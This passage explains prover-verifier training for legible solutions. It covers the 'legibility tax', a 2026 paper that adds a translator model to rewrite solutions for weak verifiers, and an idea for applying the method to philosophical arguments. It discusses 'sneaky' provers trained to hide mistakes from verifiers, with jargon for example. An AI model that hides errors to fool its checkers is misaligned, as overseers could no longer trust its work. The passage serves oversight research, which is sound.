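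Helpful solutions that were clearer to small models were also clearer to people working under a time limit, and sneaky solutions that fooled small models more often also fooled more people. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model only to find the right answer. A second model, the translator, then learns to rewrite the first one's solution in a form that a weaker model can check, while keeping the same answer. The first model therefore does not have to give up accuracy to be clear. This resembles having someone restate a difficult paper before a referee scores it, with training to keep the restatement faithful.

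The researchers trained the verifier on problems with known solutions, which philosophy lacks. One substitute would be to take arguments that experts rate highly, insert a definite mistake into each (such as a premise that doesn't support the next step) and train the verifier to find it. The sneaky prover would try to hide the mistake, perhaps with jargon or symbols. If that worked, the verifier would learn to treat jargon and symbols as signs of a possible mistake.

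Such a verifier would be good at finding the kinds of mistake people had thought to insert, but it might miss a false premise that sounds obvious. Philosophers often disagree about premises of this kind. The method could make invalid steps and irrelevant formulas easier to catch, but experts would still have to judge whether the premises are true.
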